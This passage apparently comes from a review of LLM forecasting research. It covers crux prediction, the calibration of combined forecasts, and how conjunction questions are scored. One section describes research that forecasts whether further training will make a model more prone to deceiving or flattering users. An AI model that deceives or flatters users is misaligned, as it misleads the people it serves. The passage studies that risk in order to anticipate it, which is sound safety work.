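Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, ask instead whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will disagree. They define a crux as a subquestion on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They had a small GPT model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from scouting reports, then compared the forecasts in pairs to extract the cruxes. Separately, the model read all the reports and named the cruxes it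 expected.

They grouped similar cruxes into clusters and counted the clusters that contained both predicted and actual ones. Only 13.4% did, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the predicted and actual labels at random. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The lower figures without shuffling mean that the predicted cruxes resembled each other more than they resembled the actual ones. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the model's forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

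The mismatch arises partly because the predicted cruxes were vaguer than the actual ones. In the basketball games, about 91% of the actual cruxes stated a specific value, but only 32% of the predicted ones did. When the researchers asked for specific cruxes, the shortfall against the shuffled figure shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, though the overlap stayed at about 17%. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes received only the question text, not the search results used for the forecasts.

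Reber and colleagues used eleven prompts for the Metaculus events. In one, they told the model to break the question into four to eight subquestions. In others, they asked for a scripted debate between two forecasters, or for an explanation of how the consensus might be wrong. They pooled the cruxes from all eleven prompts, so the experiment can't show whether breaking a question into parts produces better subquestions than a debate does.

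Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffled level (18.8% against 25.1% for basketball). This suggests a pipeline should attempt the question first and write its subquestions afterwards, perhaps from the points on which several attempts disagree. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether that makes forecasts more accurate. Subquestions based on disagreements would also miss errors that all the attempts share. If every forecast misreads an airline's debts in the same way, the debts aren't a crux by this definition, although they may be the most useful thing to check.

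### Who should combine the parts?

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide the clearest evidence on the last step, in which the parts become one probability. Their task is to predict whether training a model further on a given dataset will make it noticeably more prone to a given failure, such as deceiving users or flattering them. Their forecaster breaks this into four signals:

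- how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already fails before the training

An agent reads the dataset to produce the second and third signals. A logistic regression, fitted to the outcomes of earlier runs, then combines all four signals into a probability. Chen and colleagues also gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a probability, to test whether the fitted formula helped.

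| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting 22%, the share of failures | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Inkling, an open model, without extra training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Fitted formula, given the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

GPT ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, and the difference of 0.016 is within the margin of error. Yet its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast. GPT used the information in the signals sensibly to judge which cases were riskier, but it turned those judgments into poorly calibrated probabilities. If the two methods separate the cases about equally well, most of the 0.072 gap between their Brier scores comes from GPT's worse calibration. That would correspond to stated probabilities that are typically off by about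 27 percentage points.

The trained version of Inkling was much worse than GPT at ranking the cases, but it had learned from outcomes how often failures happen, and it had a better Brier score.

The formula also did well on new models and datasets, with an expected calibration error of 0.05. This is encouraging because some calibrators transferred badly between tests in Zhang and colleagues' work. But its accuracy levelled off only after about 1,000 past cases, and few pipelines have that many checked answers.

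It is less clear how much the four-part structure contributed. None of the 17 leading models that Chen and colleagues tried had an AUROC above 0.653 when prompted directly, so the signals made a large difference to the ranking. But the direct forecasters saw 100 examples from each dataset, while the agent could search all 1,000 and usually read between 100 and 200. The method also averaged five readings of the agent's report. And according to Chen and colleagues, the formula relies almost entirely on the third signal, so it depends little on the others, unlike a conclusion that needs every premise to be right.

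Peng and colleagues found a similar advantage for fitted weights when they combined two models' forecasts of the same question. They formed 1,121 pairs from models that were each less accurate than the best one in their group. A weighted sum fitted to past outcomes matched or beat the group's best model for 28% of the pairs, compared with 6% for a simple average. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were consistently too high. With weights of 0.4 each, forecasts of 50% and 60% become 44% instead of 55%. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models can't generally explain the gains, so the second model also helped.

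### Questions about two events at once

Peng and colleagues took their forecasts from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting models. Some of its questions, called combination questions, ask about two events jointly, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in the first but not the second. These questions resemble the grant pipeline more than anything else in this section does, because a model has to judge a conjunction and its forecast can later be checked against the outcome.

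Such questions can measure exactly how much the product rule worsens forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows the right probability of rain in each of two cities, and multiplies probabilities to forecast the four possible combinations. Let c be the true probability of rain in both cities minus the product. Each of the four forecasts is then wrong by c. If c is positive, the forecasts for "both" and "neither" are too low, and the forecasts for the two mixed outcomes are too high. The average Brier score is therefore exactly c² worse than the best possible.

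If each city has a 50% chance of rain and it rains in both 40% of the time, c is 0.4 − 0.25, or 0.15. The correct probabilities have an expected score of 0.165. Multiplying the two cities' probabilities gives 25% for each of the four combinations and an expected score of 0.1875. Someone who knew nothing about the weather would get the same score by treating the combinations as equally likely.

Peng and colleagues score combination questions together with ordinary ones, so their results don't show how well models judge conjunctions. The two kinds need separate scores because a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every outcome equal probability gets an error score of 0.1875 on a question with four combinations, but 0.25 on an ordinary yes-or-no question. A model could therefore look better at joint events than at single ones only because the scoring is more lenient.
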